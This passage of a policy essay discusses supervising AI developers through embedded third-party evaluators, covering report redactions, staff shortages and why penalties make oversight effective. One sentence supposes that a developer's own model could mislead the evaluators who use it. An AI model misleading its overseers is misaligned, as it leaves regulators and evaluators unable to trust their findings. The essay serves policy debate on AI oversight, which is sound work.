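Outsiders cannot easily judge a supervisor whose evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to hand over the full report. White (2026), head of the company's British and Irish business, accepted in a letter to the committee that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

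Developers do not always redact this much. In METR's project with four developers, they removed almost nothing important to the project's conclusions. The later report was about how fast Anthropic's research was advancing, which is much closer to a trade secret. A law could let developers keep such evidence from competitors but require them to show the regulator everything.

Secrecy can also cover what employees tell evaluators. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but readers may not be able to tell whether OpenAI refused because the claim was false or because it was inconvenient.

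But more access also creates more opportunities for leaks. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US bank regulators limited how they send and store their most sensitive examination data, and that they may instead review it at the bank. Evaluators of AI models could likewise leave the weights on the developer's machines.

### Too few experts

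Many of the people best able to supervise AI companies work for those companies. Christoph cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than twice the 72 people in its compliance and safety teams in July 2026. Competition for specialists is also intense. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused.

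A permanent team needs fewer people than a series of separate investigations, because it does not have to learn how the company works each time. Fifty people could supervise five developers, with a team of ten for each. A team of ten is much smaller than the one that supervised JPMorgan in 2012, but an AI developer has fewer separate businesses than a large bank. The teams would still need a common method. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, EconoTimes reports.

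AI can do some of the supervision. METR, for example, used most of its free computing at Anthropic to analyse data. But an evaluator that relies on the developer's own model has to consider whether that model could mislead it.

### Why supervisors need penalties behind them

A developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes uncomfortable. Most regulators would need longer than Transluce's six weeks to complete a first exchange of letters, but Transluce's next assessment depends on terms that OpenAI has yet to settle. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to avoid a public dispute. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation.

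Penalties also give a company a reason to fix the problems a supervisor finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Publicity can give findings some influence, but Silicon Valley Bank ignored warnings from an agency with far more authority than METR.

Supervision in turn makes penalties more effective by raising the chance that someone detects a breach and can prove it. In the earlier example, a developer that gained $100 million had a 20% chance of paying a fine three years later, so deterring it required a fine of $666 million. Suppose permanent evaluators raise the chance of discovery from 60% to 90%. Because the evaluators have seen the evidence themselves, the regulator is also more likely to open a case (80%, up from 60%), and the case is more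 likely to end in a fine (80%, up from 70%). If courts still uphold 80% of fines, the developer's chance of paying is 46%, and the required fine falls to $289 million. If the case also takes one year instead of three, the required fine falls to $239 million.

Evaluators can also record how a model behaves while it is still in use, so a later case depends less on whether the developer kept every part of the old service. Each release gives them another chance to notice a repeated bad practice.

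This works only if the evaluators can tell a regulator what they find. Anthropic's draft bill would require them to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours. A skipped safety test might not count as an imminent danger, so a law would need a broader duty to report. It should also protect evaluators who report a breach, since laws that protect a company's employees may not cover people who work for someone else.

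A developer's staff will be less open with an evaluator whose notes may be used in a lawsuit, and the developer may argue that officials who watched a practice for months had accepted it. Regulators can reduce these problems by imposing lighter penalties for faults that a developer reveals and corrects, and by reserving their heaviest fines for false information, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.
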